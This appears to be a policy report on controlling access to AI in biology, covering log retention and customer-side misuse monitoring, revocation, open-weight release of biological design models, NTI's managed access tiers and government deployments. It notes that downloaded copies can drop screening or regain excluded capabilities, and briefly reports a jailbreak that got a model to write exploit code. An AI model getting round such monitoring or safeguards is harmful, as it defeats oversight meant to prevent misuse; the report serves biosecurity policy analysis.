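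A 30-day retention period seems short for biology. A weapons project would probably take months, so a reviewer who first becomes suspicious on day 90 could read only the records from the last 30 days and whatever the system had flagged before then. More sensitive flagging would preserve more evidence, along with more of honest virologists' work.

The laboratory's own supervisor may have less information than Anthropic's reviewers. Anthropic offers a Compliance API that sends account activity to a customer's security tools, but for its developer platform that activity doesn't include prompts or answers. To watch for insider misuse there, a university would have to log the conversations itself. Otherwise the supervisor would have to judge researchers by activity such as how often they log in, which reveals little about what a virologist is doing.

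### The conflict with confidential research

A drug company's prompts might contain the sequence of an unpublished antibody, a patient's side effects or a client's data. Many companies with sensitive data therefore want zero data retention, which means the developer does not store their prompts or the answers. Anthropic's 30-day rule ended this option for the Mythos models. Anthropic let eligible cyber customers keep it for Mythos 5.2 until a replacement was ready, but didn't mention life scientists. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 without retention. A drug company might so have had to choose between keeping its research private and using the version that would answer its questions.

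The replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which Anthropic now lists among its data arrangements. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own keys if it wants. Anthropic's automated systems look across sessions and accounts for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological capabilities for an attack, or stolen credentials. They send alerts to the customer, whose own employees investigate. Many regulated companies want their own staff to do the reviewing because only certain people may see some of the material, such as drug-safety reports, an example Anthropic gives.

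The customer then has to assign people to review the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. If 200 scientists each have 50 sessions a week and the system wrongly flags 1 percent of them, the company gets 100 false alerts a week, which take 25 hours to review at 15 minutes each. A startup with three scientists would get only one or two a week, but the reviewer might be the scientist whose session was flagged.

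Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 customers, and those it names are mostly banks, payment companies and software firms. A bank is probably most worried about thieves using stolen credentials, so it wants to investigate and is the right recipient for the alert. In biology, the threat may be the head of the laboratory or the institution itself, and an alert sent only to them would warn them that someone had noticed. Anthropic runs the detection and could perhaps act on an alert too, but its announcement describes only the customer's response.

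OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, seems better suited to dealing with a dishonest customer. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company receives the category and severity of an alert but not the conversation. It can decide on enforcement from that information, and a customer can choose to share more if it appeals. A front company that refused to explain an alert would probably lose access, but so might an honest drug company that couldn't explain one without revealing a secret project. An outside reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement could read the conversation and tell OpenAI only whether it fits the approved research.

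Confidentiality also depends on which features scientists use. EFS doesn't cover Anthropic's code execution tool, which may keep data for up to 30 days, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its API to block features that EFS doesn't cover. A researcher who has Claude run code on an unpublished sequence could therefore leave a copy with Anthropic without realizing it. Neither EFS nor zero data retention is available in Claude Science, Anthropic's application for researchers. Even customers with zero data retention are subject to the two-year exception for flagged sessions, which a virologist might trigger every week, far more often than an accountant would.

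### Departures, shared keys and old approvals

A laboratory can lose control of its access without anyone meaning harm. An API key is a password that software uses, and the AI developer sees which key sent a request but not which person. A postdoc might paste a key into a script on a shared drive, and the key would still work after he left. OpenAI forbids customers from sharing login credentials between users or transferring API keys to third parties, but it would have trouble noticing colleagues sharing them. The laboratory should issue a separate key for each person or program, set it to expire after perhaps 90 days, and restrict its use to the laboratory's own network where possible.

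Staff turnover leads to the same problem with ordinary accounts. If a group of 50 users loses ten people a year and forgets to close one in ten of their accounts, it adds about one abandoned account every year. The university's personnel office knows when people leave, so it should be able to close their accounts automatically. Students, visitors and contractors need more attention because they may not be on the payroll.

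A customer can also change after it is vetted. Under OpenAI's general contract, a customer's subsidiaries may use its workspace, and the contract can pass to a buyer on 30 days' notice. A month after announcing its sale, a carefully vetted biotech company could be part of a conglomerate that OpenAI has never examined. Clause 2 would require the customer to report the change, and OpenAI should treat that report as a new application.

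Depending on the order form, the general contract may renew automatically, without anyone asking about biosafety or who still works in the laboratory. The biology addendum has no end date, so a forgotten approval continues. If OpenAI added an end date, it could send reminders two months ahead so that a missed form doesn't interrupt an experiment.

### From an alert to reinstatement or a ban

In this hypothetical case, OpenAI has approved a vaccine company to use a general model in its work on growing influenza virus, and the company's conversations with the model stay in the company's own cloud storage. The powers in this case are those in OpenAI's two contracts.

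| When | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 2 a.m. | OpenAI's automated monitor | Flags a series of requests about how a different virus spreads, all sent with one of the company's API keys |
| Monday, 9 a.m. | An OpenAI reviewer | Sees a severe biology alert but not the requests, suspends the company's relaxed safeguards and notifies it |
| Monday, noon | The company's named lead | Disables the key, saves the logs and reads the requests |
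| Tuesday | The lead and the biosafety officer | Trace the key to a script written by a postdoc who left in August, and check whether anyone has done related laboratory work |
| Friday | The company | Sends OpenAI the requests, the postdoc's explanation and a plan for replacing its keys |
| The following Wednesday | The OpenAI reviewer | Restores access, restores it with conditions or ends it |

If the lead had noticed the requests first, she would have had 24 hours to tell OpenAI. With EFS, the 2 a.m. alert would go to the company, and the next step would depend on when someone there read it.

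The Monday suspension affects every scientist at the company, because the reviewer doesn't yet know whether the problem is one key or the whole organization. Once the company has disabled the key and explained where it came from, OpenAI could let the other scientists resume work while the investigation continues. Anthropic allows for similar partial measures in its cyber program, where it reserves the right to narrow a customer's exemptions as well as revoke them (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026).

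The final decision depends on who sent the requests. If the postdoc reused the script to analyze published data at his new job, the company still mishandled its key, but OpenAI could reasonably reinstate the company once its new keys have expiry dates. If he didn't send them, someone else has the key, and the suspension should last until the company finds out how they got it. If a current employee sent the requests and tried to hide them, OpenAI should permanently exclude that employee and find out whether his supervisor knew. It should ban the company if the supervisor knew or if the company refuses to explain.

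OpenAI can end the biology access at once. It must give the customer 30 days to fix a material breach before ending the general contract, though it can keep the service suspended in the meantime. It may keep abusive content afterwards and share information about it where reasonably necessary to protect others from harm. That would presumably allow it to warn the police or another AI developer, so the employee couldn't simply continue elsewhere.

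### What revocation can't undo

Revocation works for a hosted model because every request goes through computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. The developer can refuse further requests from one API key, one company or everyone, as Anthropic did when it suspended its models in June. A banned user still has his talent, equipment and materials, but he can't use that model again unless he gets in under a different identity.

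He also keeps the answers. OpenAI's general contract gives the customer ownership of the model's output, and OpenAI deletes only its own copies when the contract ends. A duty to delete the answers would do little, since he could already have printed a protocol or learned it. Someone could also save thousands of answers and use them to train another model. OpenAI forbids customers to build competing models this way, and Anthropic warns that capabilities copied this way could be released without adequate safeguards.

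How much revocation achieves depends on the kind of help an attacker needs. If he needs troubleshooting every week for 20 weeks and the developer cuts him off after four, he loses 80 percent of the help. If he needs one design that the model can produce in an afternoon, he may have it before anyone reads the alert. The developer should vet users more strictly before granting access when a single answer could be dangerous.

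Biohub, a nonprofit that develops biological AI models, reserves the right in its *Acceptable Use Policy* to monitor its hosted services and suspend or end access to them. But when users download a model's weights and run it on their own computers, the developer has no requests to monitor or refuse. It can still cancel the license, withhold updates and sue. A university would probably delete its copy to avoid a lawsuit, but an attacker could keep using the model, and the developer might never know.

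## Controlling the release of biological design model weights

A biological design model is trained on sequences or structures to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. Universities build most of the published models, and anyone can download the weights of roughly a quarter, according to *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI systems. A developer can't recall those weights, so before release it has to make most of the decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic can still change afterwards.

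What people write to a chat model may reveal their purpose. A user of Evo 2, a model of DNA, gives it a genetic sequence and gets back more sequence or an estimate of how a mutation affects function. The sequence usually reveals less about the user's purpose than a written question would, and few biological design models are trained to refuse requests. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) argues that rules designed around content filters and refusals don't fit such tools. A company that hosts a model can still compare incoming sequences with a list of pathogens, but someone who runs a downloaded copy can remove that check.

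Most models in Epoch AI's database have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, which are the individual numbers in the weights. At two bytes each, a billion parameters take up 2 gigabytes, so many of these models fit on a good laptop. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and needs about 80 gigabytes, so it requires hardware of the kind that universities own or cloud companies rent out. The largest training runs for biology used about a hundredth of the computing power used to train frontier language models.

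Epoch AI thinks data limits progress in this field more than computing power does. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) likewise tie a model's capabilities, including the worrying ones, to the type of data used to train it. So the two main things a developer can control are the training data and the weights. Three well-known releases handled them differently.

### AlphaFold 3

In May 2024, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of it, announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules, and how they fit together. DeepMind had released the code for the previous version but did not do so for AlphaFold 3 (IndiaAI, 2024). Scientists could use the model only through a web server.

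DeepMind's stated reason for withholding the code and weights was largely commercial. According to a *Nature* report quoted by Human Progress, the company argued that a server balanced access for research against its commercial interests, since Isomorphic Labs was using the model to look for drugs. Scientists objected that they couldn't reproduce a published result without the code or weights. DeepMind soon promised to release both within six months, and did so on November 11, 2024.

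Anyone can download the AlphaFold 3 code for non-commercial use, but the weights require a separate request. (Boston University tells its researchers that the code is open source, but that term usually means commercial use is also allowed.) According to its request form, Google DeepMind offers the weights free for non-commercial purposes, grants access at its sole discretion and aims to reply within two or three business days. Users must get the weights directly from Google, so one laboratory may not pass them to another.

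The AlphaFold 3 terms quoted in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) restrict the model's weights and output to non-commercial organizations, including universities, government bodies and journalism organizations. A nonprofit newsroom could therefore qualify, but a startup developing an antiviral could not. This restriction makes sense as protection for Isomorphic Labs' business but is hard to explain as a biosecurity measure.

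DeepMind's web server refuses predictions for certain viral proteins, according to *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper introducing a model of viral genomes. This looks like a safety measure, but it doesn't restrict scientists who have the weights, because they can run the model without the server.

The commercial restriction also gave other developers a reason to build substitutes. DeepMind had published a description of its method, and in November 2024 researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a similar model, under a license that allows commercial use. This gave companies that couldn't use AlphaFold 3 an alternative. Restricting one model's weights limits access to a capability only until someone else releases a comparable model.

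### ESM3

EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers, announced ESM3 in June 2024. The model works with a protein's sequence, structure and function together, and scientists use it to design new proteins. The largest version has 98 billion parameters. EvolutionaryScale offered ESM3 through an API and released the weights of ESM3-open, a version with 1.4 billion parameters, under a non-commercial license.

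EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences and federally listed select agents from the training data for ESM3-open, the small model that scientists can download, so it learned less about viruses. Scientists can use the large model only where the company can monitor them.

The company presumably removed the viral data for safety. Keeping the largest version behind an API helped it both sell access to its most capable model and supervise its use. NTI found that companies making such decisions often consider commerce, security and possible misuse together, so outsiders can't tell how much of the restriction would remain without the commercial motive.

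### Evo 2

Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, had no such product to protect. Its *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all* (2025) announced Evo 2, which Arc had released as a preprint on February 19, 2025. Arc shared the model's weights, its training data and the code for training and running it, along with a hosted interface called Evo Designer. The Apache 2.0 license lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially, so Arc doesn't decide who gets it.

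Evo 2's developers trained it on about 9 trillion base pairs, or letters of DNA, from all domains of life, but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. They did this to reduce misuse, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year*. Eukaryotes include plants and fungi as well as people, so the exclusion also affects scientists who study viruses in tomatoes.

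### Does leaving out data work?

*The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) describes the Evo 2 team's finding that excluding the viral data made the model worse at modeling human viruses and making predictions about them. Arc could therefore publish a strong general model that was weak in the area that worried it most.

However, Epoch AI warns that people with a model's weights can recover a capability its developer tried to exclude, and early tests with Evo 2 support this. Data exclusion still protects against someone who uses the downloaded model unmodified, but it protects much less against a skilled team, which is also the kind of attacker most likely to use a biological design model effectively.

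It is also unclear how much data developers need to exclude. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, raises the possibility that models learn about dangerous organisms from distantly related harmless ones, because all life shares common ancestry. If so, developers could exclude a lot of viral data and accomplish little. But if much of the worrying ability comes from pathogen data, leaving out a small part of biology could remove it. The drop in Evo 2's performance suggests that the excluded viruses mattered, but results from one model aren't enough to show how widely this holds.

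Excluding viral data from the training of biological design models hinders virologists most. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, a 2026 paper that introduces the virus model LucaVirus, attributes the limited use of the ESM and Evo models in virology partly to biosafety constraints. Some virologists respond by training their own models on viral data. This shifts the capability from a large, closely watched model to smaller ones whose developers may have no biosecurity staff.

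Those developers often judge the risk themselves. The Protein Set Transformer team considered its model low-risk partly because only 0.2 percent of the viruses in its training data infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models whose training data do include human pathogens, but considers them much safer than Evo because they analyze sequences and don't generate new ones. That difference is real, but NTI's list of potential misuses includes predicting a pathogen's properties, which doesn't require generating anything. Both teams may well be right about their models, but their judgments don't replace an assessment by someone with no stake in publishing.

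Controls on databases have a similar weakness. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, requires users to register with an institutional email address. Epoch AI counted 38 models trained on GISAID data. An NTI interviewee described biological tools as a condensed form of their training data. If that is right, releasing the weights of a model trained on GISAID data gives unregistered users some of the information that GISAID limits to registered users.

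### NTI's framework, step by step

NTI published its managed access framework in January 2026, after interviews with developers and a workshop with outside experts. The voluntary framework gives developers a way to decide who should get a tool and in what form.

The developer first considers what harm someone could do with the tool. NTI lists scenarios for eight kinds of tool, adapted from work by the research organization RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The developer then looks for features that raise the risk: new experimental data that nobody else has, designs very different from anything in nature, and the ability to work across many organisms. The risk is higher still if laboratory tests have shown that the designs work.

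The developer uses these answers to choose one of four risk levels. The level determines who may download the full model and who may use it through an API, as the table shows.

| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may have the full model | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A general model of diverse proteins or genomes, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
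| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus to avoid existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to want it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | A model trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new experimental data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to want it |

At each level above the lowest, NTI would apply the same checks to API users as it would to people downloading models one level down. An API host can watch for unusual numbers of queries and keep its screening in place, so it doesn't need to know as much about each user beforehand.

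The developer next checks the applicants. For "identifiable, legitimate users", an automated check of an email address or phone number and a look at the person's affiliation are enough. Where users must have a reason for access, they also have to show an ID or take a call, and show that they belong to the scientific community, for example through publications. Where access is for a specific project, the developer looks at grant documents and contacts someone else at the institution who knows about the work.

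Finally, the developer sets rules for sharing. A level 2 license should let users pass the model only to people who would also qualify for access. At levels 3 and 4, the license should forbid sharing, and NTI suggests requiring a real signature instead of a click to accept the terms. The developer could also let users work with the weights on protected computers that prevent them from taking a copy.

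NTI doesn't assign AlphaFold 3 or Evo 2 to a level, but judging by its examples, AlphaFold 3 looks most like level 1, where everyone could download the weights. Evo 2 looks more like level 2, where people would have to pass a check before getting the full model, and successful laboratory tests of its designs could put it higher. In practice, Google checks applicants for AlphaFold 3, while Arc lets anyone download Evo 2. If these placements are right, the less dangerous model is the more restricted one, as one would expect if commercial interests influenced access more than biosecurity did.

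Following the framework takes staff that many academic groups don't have. If 3,000 people a year request a popular model, level 2 checks would take 250 hours at five minutes each, and level 3 checks would take 1,500 hours at half an hour each, which is most of a full-time job. The graduate student who built the model may also have left by then. NTI therefore wants funders to pay for hosting and for the shared platforms it proposes.

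In early 2026, Yassif, writing for NTI, described plans to define the risk tiers more clearly and build a platform to demonstrate managed access. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, is designing managed access into its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a system of AI agents and biological tools. CEPI is also considering an automated biosecurity agent to oversee the system, though technical development has only just begun.

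### How many tools have safeguards

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published their Global Risk Index in September 2025. They found 1,131 biological AI tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 were "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 were "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case review. The other 29 required no immediate action.

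Zakaria reports that more than 60 percent of the tools in the highest category were open source, which means at least eight of the 13. Most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the research. These proportions don't apply to all 1,131 tools, because the researchers picked the 57 for being advanced.

Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reported that fewer than 3 percent of more than 360 models had any safeguards. Epoch AI's newer survey covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, and the table gives its main figures.

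| Practice | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Any documented safeguard, all models | 3.2% |
| Any documented safeguard, frontier language models | 95% |
| Any documented safeguard, all other models | 1.4% |
| Documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| Public code for running the model | 58% |
| Public training data | 46% |
| Public weights | 23% |
| Available only through an API | 3.8% |

The 1.4 percent is only about 17 models. Roughly a third had filtered training data, and about one screened user inputs or outputs.

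The true share of specialist models with safeguards is probably somewhat higher. A language model extracted most of the information from published papers, and Epoch AI's staff checked every safeguard it found but not every paper where it found none. Some developers may also have taken precautions without writing about them. But even if Epoch AI missed half of the safeguards, more than 95 percent of the specialist models would still have none.

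Many of these models don't need safeguards, so that figure is less alarming than it sounds. A tool that predicts how well a drug dissolves, for example, can be open to everyone. Frontier Model Forum similarly leaves many defensive and analytic tools out of its main concern. The share of high-risk tools with adequate safeguards would be a more useful figure, but neither survey provides it. Epoch AI didn't judge whether the safeguards work, and most of the index's Red tools were open source, which limits what any safeguard could do.

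Developers can also build many models from a single release. Epoch AI found that 253 of the models it examined started from an existing model, including 58 built on ESM-2, an older protein model from the same line as ESM3. Making a widely used base model safer might improve dozens of later ones, if their developers don't undo the change. Focusing on a few base models and the Red tools would probably achieve more than asking a thousand small groups to write risk assessments.

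RAND is building a successor to the index, called the Risk Index Observatory, to keep tracking new tools. It will publish summaries and share the details with trusted government users. RAND also plans a calculator that lets developers estimate their own model's risk and points them to possible safeguards. This could help a team like the one behind Protein Set Transformer, though the estimate would depend on what the team entered.

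### What the developer can see and undo

The main ways to release a model differ most in what the developer learns about its use and what it can change later.

| Option | What the developer sees | What it can undo | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted interface | Who uses the model, what they enter and what they get | It can block a user, add a safeguard or withdraw the model, but it can't take back results | AlphaFold 3's server; the largest ESM3 |
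| Weights on request | Who asked and what they told the developer, but not what they do with the model | It can refuse new applicants and cancel licenses, but it can't delete copies | AlphaFold 3's weights |
| Filtered open release | Little beyond the number of downloads | It can change only later versions | ESM3-open; Evo 2 |
| Full release | Little beyond the number of downloads | It can change only later versions | ESM-2 |

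Filtered and full release look the same in the middle columns because the filter affects what the model can do on the day of release but gives the developer no more control afterwards, even if the developer later learns that the filter was too weak.

Releasing weights on request is closer to open release than it may seem, because one approved user can make the model available to everyone by posting a copy online, even if the license forbids it. In a hypothetical case where 2,000 people have the weights and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking them, the chance of a leak in the first year is about 18 percent. This option therefore suits models that would do limited harm if misused, or models that go to very few people.

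A developer can also publish the code and training data but keep the weights private. NTI considers this an effective control when training the model costs too much for most people to repeat. Training costs in biology range from about a day on a single graphics processor to several million dollars. Withholding the weights of a cheap model achieves almost nothing if the data and training code are public. Withholding the weights of a model the size of Evo 2 would exclude most individuals but not a government or a large company.

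### The case for full release

Scientists have good reasons to want the weights. They can't fully check a published result if the company that produced it controls the only copy of the model. The company may also change or withdraw a hosted model, so an experiment may not be repeatable six months later. Many journals and funders require authors to share their tools, and NTI's interviewees described having to negotiate exceptions.

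Scientists who have the weights can also adapt a model to problems its developer never considered, as the 58 models derived from ESM-2 show. A laboratory that runs the model itself doesn't have to send unpublished sequences to anyone. One of NTI's interviewees said some scientists are reluctant to identify themselves because their research interests might make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

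Supporters of openness also question how dangerous the models are. Frosst, Hooker and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on AI and biological risk, found that studies were often speculative or weak in their methods, and concluded that the biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk. Turning a design into an organism also remains difficult, and the Evo 2 team acknowledges that making long DNA molecules and putting them into living cells is slow and expensive. If this laboratory work is the main obstacle, restricting the models would barely slow an attacker while making work harder for honest scientists.

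The review dates from December 2024, before Evo 2 and probably before many of the tools in the Global Risk Index, but its conclusion may still hold. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND roadmap on AI and biological weapons, told Axios in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026)). But she was more concerned about open-source biological tools and data than about proprietary ones, which companies already restrict.

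The best reply to the open-science case is that a developer who restricts a harmless model can still release it next year, delaying research by a year, while one who releases a dangerous model can't take it back. This argument justifies caution with tools that a credible assessment rates as high-risk. It doesn't justify restricting everything, since delaying a thousand harmless tools by a year would set research back considerably.

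Restricting the weights also hinders science less than it might seem. A developer can give reviewers the full weights under an agreement, so that they can check the results without the weights being made public. NTI expects hosting to widen access, which would mostly benefit biologists who lack the computers or programming skills to run a model themselves. Hosting wouldn't help a biologist who wants to study the model's internals or keep her sequences private.

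Trump and colleagues propose that developers temporarily withhold a model if tests reveal a worrying capability, so that outside experts have time to strengthen defenses, for example by updating the screening of DNA orders. They think biology needs longer than the 30-day maximum for early government access under a June 2026 White House order on cybersecurity, because a biological assessment may take months. They want the restriction to end when set conditions are met, such as the completion of an audit or a written decision that release can go ahead, and they want the developer to publish those conditions at the start.

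The proposal suits a model like Evo 2, which its developers intended to publish anyway and could have held back for a few months with little harm to science. It would be less useful for a model whose danger no update to screening or vaccines could offset, because that danger would remain when the restriction ended. A company could also use the delay to protect its market, so the proposal would admit independent auditors, public-health laboratories and qualified scientists from other countries during the restriction. Someone would still have to choose and check them, and a small university group would need help to do it.

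## Access for governments and national laboratories

Unlike a small university group, a government already has staff and records for deciding who may work with dangerous material. The US government uses AI companies' models in its own laboratories and has worked with Anthropic to admit outside scientists. In June 2026 it issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models.

### Deployments at the national laboratories

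The US Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are best known for their work on nuclear weapons, but Los Alamos and Livermore also do biological research.

OpenAI began working with Los Alamos National Laboratory to test OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2024) planned to have experts and novices carry out a harmless laboratory protocol with help from GPT-4o, which could look at their equipment through a camera. Routine tasks, such as growing cells or putting foreign DNA into an organism, would stand in for more dangerous ones. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) described nonexperts who used AI guidance to learn how to engineer *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin and how to purify the insulin. The laboratory concluded that AI can improve novices' ability to run complex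 experiments, for good or ill. But its short account doesn't give the number of participants or compare them with people who worked without AI, so it is weak evidence of uplift.

A broader agreement followed in January 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes a plan to install o1 or a similar reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from Livermore and Sandia would share. The intended uses included finding new ways to treat disease and detecting biological threats earlier. OpenAI's figure of 15,000 scientists is roughly the number who work at all the national laboratories, not the number who use the model. The plan seems to have gone ahead, since *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) lists deployments at all three laboratories.

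In July 2025, Anthropic made Claude for Enterprise, its product for large organizations, available to Livermore's entire staff. Biologists could use it to process simulation data for biosecurity research and to speed up threat detection. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab*, staff would later get a version for unclassified data that needs stronger security.

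Anthropic later joined the Genesis Mission, DOE's program to speed up science with AI. Its biology goals include early warning of pandemics and faster drug development. Most of the announcement describes what Anthropic hopes to provide, so it is limited evidence of actual use.

| Laboratory and developer | Model | Setting | Users | Biological task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, OpenAI (study announced in 2024) | GPT-4o in the original plan | Physical laboratory | – | Engineering bacteria to make insulin |
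| Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, OpenAI (2025) | o1 or a similar model | Supercomputer at Los Alamos | – | Disease treatment and threat detection |
| Livermore, Anthropic (2025) | Claude for Enterprise | Laboratory-wide accounts | About 10,000 people with access | Biosecurity simulations and threat detection |
| Livermore, OpenAI (2026) | GPT-Rosalind | Alongside simulation and laboratory testing | – | Vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures |
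| DOE laboratories, Anthropic (Genesis Mission) | Claude | Potentially all 17 laboratories | – | Pandemic warning and drug development |

A government deployment doesn't necessarily relax any biological safeguards. GPT-Rosalind is the only one of the five models that its developer restricts to vetted life-science users. In its announcement, Anthropic describes Livermore's security features but mentions no exemption from its biology classifiers, so a Livermore virologist may have met the same blocks as the public.

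### Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI opened two routes to GPT-Rosalind in late May 2026, when it launched Rosalind Biodefense.

The first is for teams building tools such as outbreak models, early-warning systems and DNA screening. OpenAI pays for their access to the model and helps launch their tools. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first participants, screens DNA orders by what a sequence is likely to do, which could catch a dangerous design that isn't on any list. The Decoder also names SecureDNA, which uses the model for the same purpose. OpenAI doesn't say whether the program lets such companies ask how dangerous orders get past screening.

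The second route is for selected US government and allied partners with approved public-health or biodefense missions. Livermore is using GPT-Rosalind to help interpret data and choose promising countermeasures for testing. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to connect the model to a protein-engineering platform for screening mutant enzymes that could be useful in treatments. The laboratory also wants to characterize emerging biological threats. CEPI, the vaccine coalition, is applying the model to its 100 Days Mission for faster vaccine development. One immediate target is the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola, which had no licensed vaccine when Buntz reported on an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda.

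OpenAI accepted applications to Rosalind Biodefense from around the world in May, more than three months before it opened the commercial GPT-Rosalind program to organizations outside the United States. In the interim, a French group working on outbreak detection could apply, but a French cancer-drug company could not. The difference makes sense if OpenAI expected more public benefit from biodefense work, but it also shows that the company could consider foreign applicants when it chose to.

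OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a pathway called Government Trusted Access, with authorized users, clearly bounded missions and expert review of the model's scientific output. OpenAI can narrow or revoke access. A footnote says the approved uses do not include designing, planning, conducting or troubleshooting dangerous gain-of-function research. This exclusion is clearer than the term "acute risks" in OpenAI's older program, which was left undefined. A biodefense team that wants to make a virus more transmissible should expect a refusal, even if it says the work is defensive.

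However, OpenAI takes its definition of that research from Executive Order 14292 or any US framework that succeeds it. The company doesn't have to write its own definition, but a government that wanted help with such research could narrow OpenAI's exclusion by narrowing the definition.

An agency with access to a model also needs people who can use it. According to Buntz, the president's 2027 budget request would cut $356 million from the federal office that prepares for health emergencies but spare medical-countermeasure work. An agency with too few epidemiologists might get faster analyses but lack the staff to act on them.

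### How laboratory access differs from commercial access

The national laboratories can investigate their staff more thoroughly than an AI company can, because a security clearance involves a background investigation, which reveals much more about a person than OpenAI's ID check. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't describe a clearance as a condition for using their models at the laboratories. OpenAI promises that researchers with clearances will advise on the laboratories' use of its models for nuclear security, but it makes no similar promise for biology.

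If the model runs on Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer and not on the developer's servers, the developer may see only what the laboratory chooses to share. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement who monitors the conversations on Venado or whether the company could switch the model off. This arrangement keeps sensitive research inside the laboratory, but the laboratory may be the only one policing its use of the model.

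Livermore's Claude deployment includes audit logs and role-based permissions, but someone has to read the logs. If each of the 10,000 people who can use the model had just one conversation flagged per year, reviewers would have to read about 40 every working day.

Federally funded experiments also must follow rules that a private company can sometimes avoid, though the July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research would not apply to most design work on a machine like Venado. Los Alamos had its human-subjects board approve the insulin study, but such boards mainly protect participants and are not set up to judge what those participants could later do with their new skills.

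Outsiders can check much less about a classified project, which may not even have a public name, than about university research, where biosafety committees have to publish their minutes. Secrecy is reasonable when a project deals with weaknesses in a country's defenses, but it also means that journalists and other scientists can't tell whether a "threat assessment" studies existing viruses or designs new ones.

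### The government's part in admission

By August 2026, Anthropic had enrolled the first life scientists in its Mythos program in partnership with the US government. The government's role in admissions is unclear, so a rejected applicant may not know whether to ask the company or the government to reconsider.

Officials may know things that a developer doesn't, such as that a foreign company is a front for a weapons program or that an applicant has lost permission to work with dangerous pathogens. A warning would help the developer even if the details had to stay secret. But if officials can also choose among equally safe applicants, they might favor laboratories in an important senator's state or exclude scientists who have criticized the administration. Publishing the criteria and recording who made each decision would make that harder.

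The government also influences which models applicants can use. After the suspension in June, Anthropic promised to give designated officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so they could test both before broad release. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks to the government quickly. These commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic wants a standard that also applies to other developers.

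### The June 2026 suspension

The sequence below comes mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and the company's statement on the day of the order.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of cybersecurity partners |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. Eastern | Anthropic receives an order to cut off all foreign nationals, then disables both models for everyone |
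| June 26 | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it could not comply by blocking only the people the order covered. Its other models stayed available.

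The letter cited national security but gave no specific details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

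Anthropic objected that this was a narrow jailbreak with little effect. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the order did little to keep the capability from foreigners, who could use another model. But Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, and the public has seen much more of its reasoning than of the government's.

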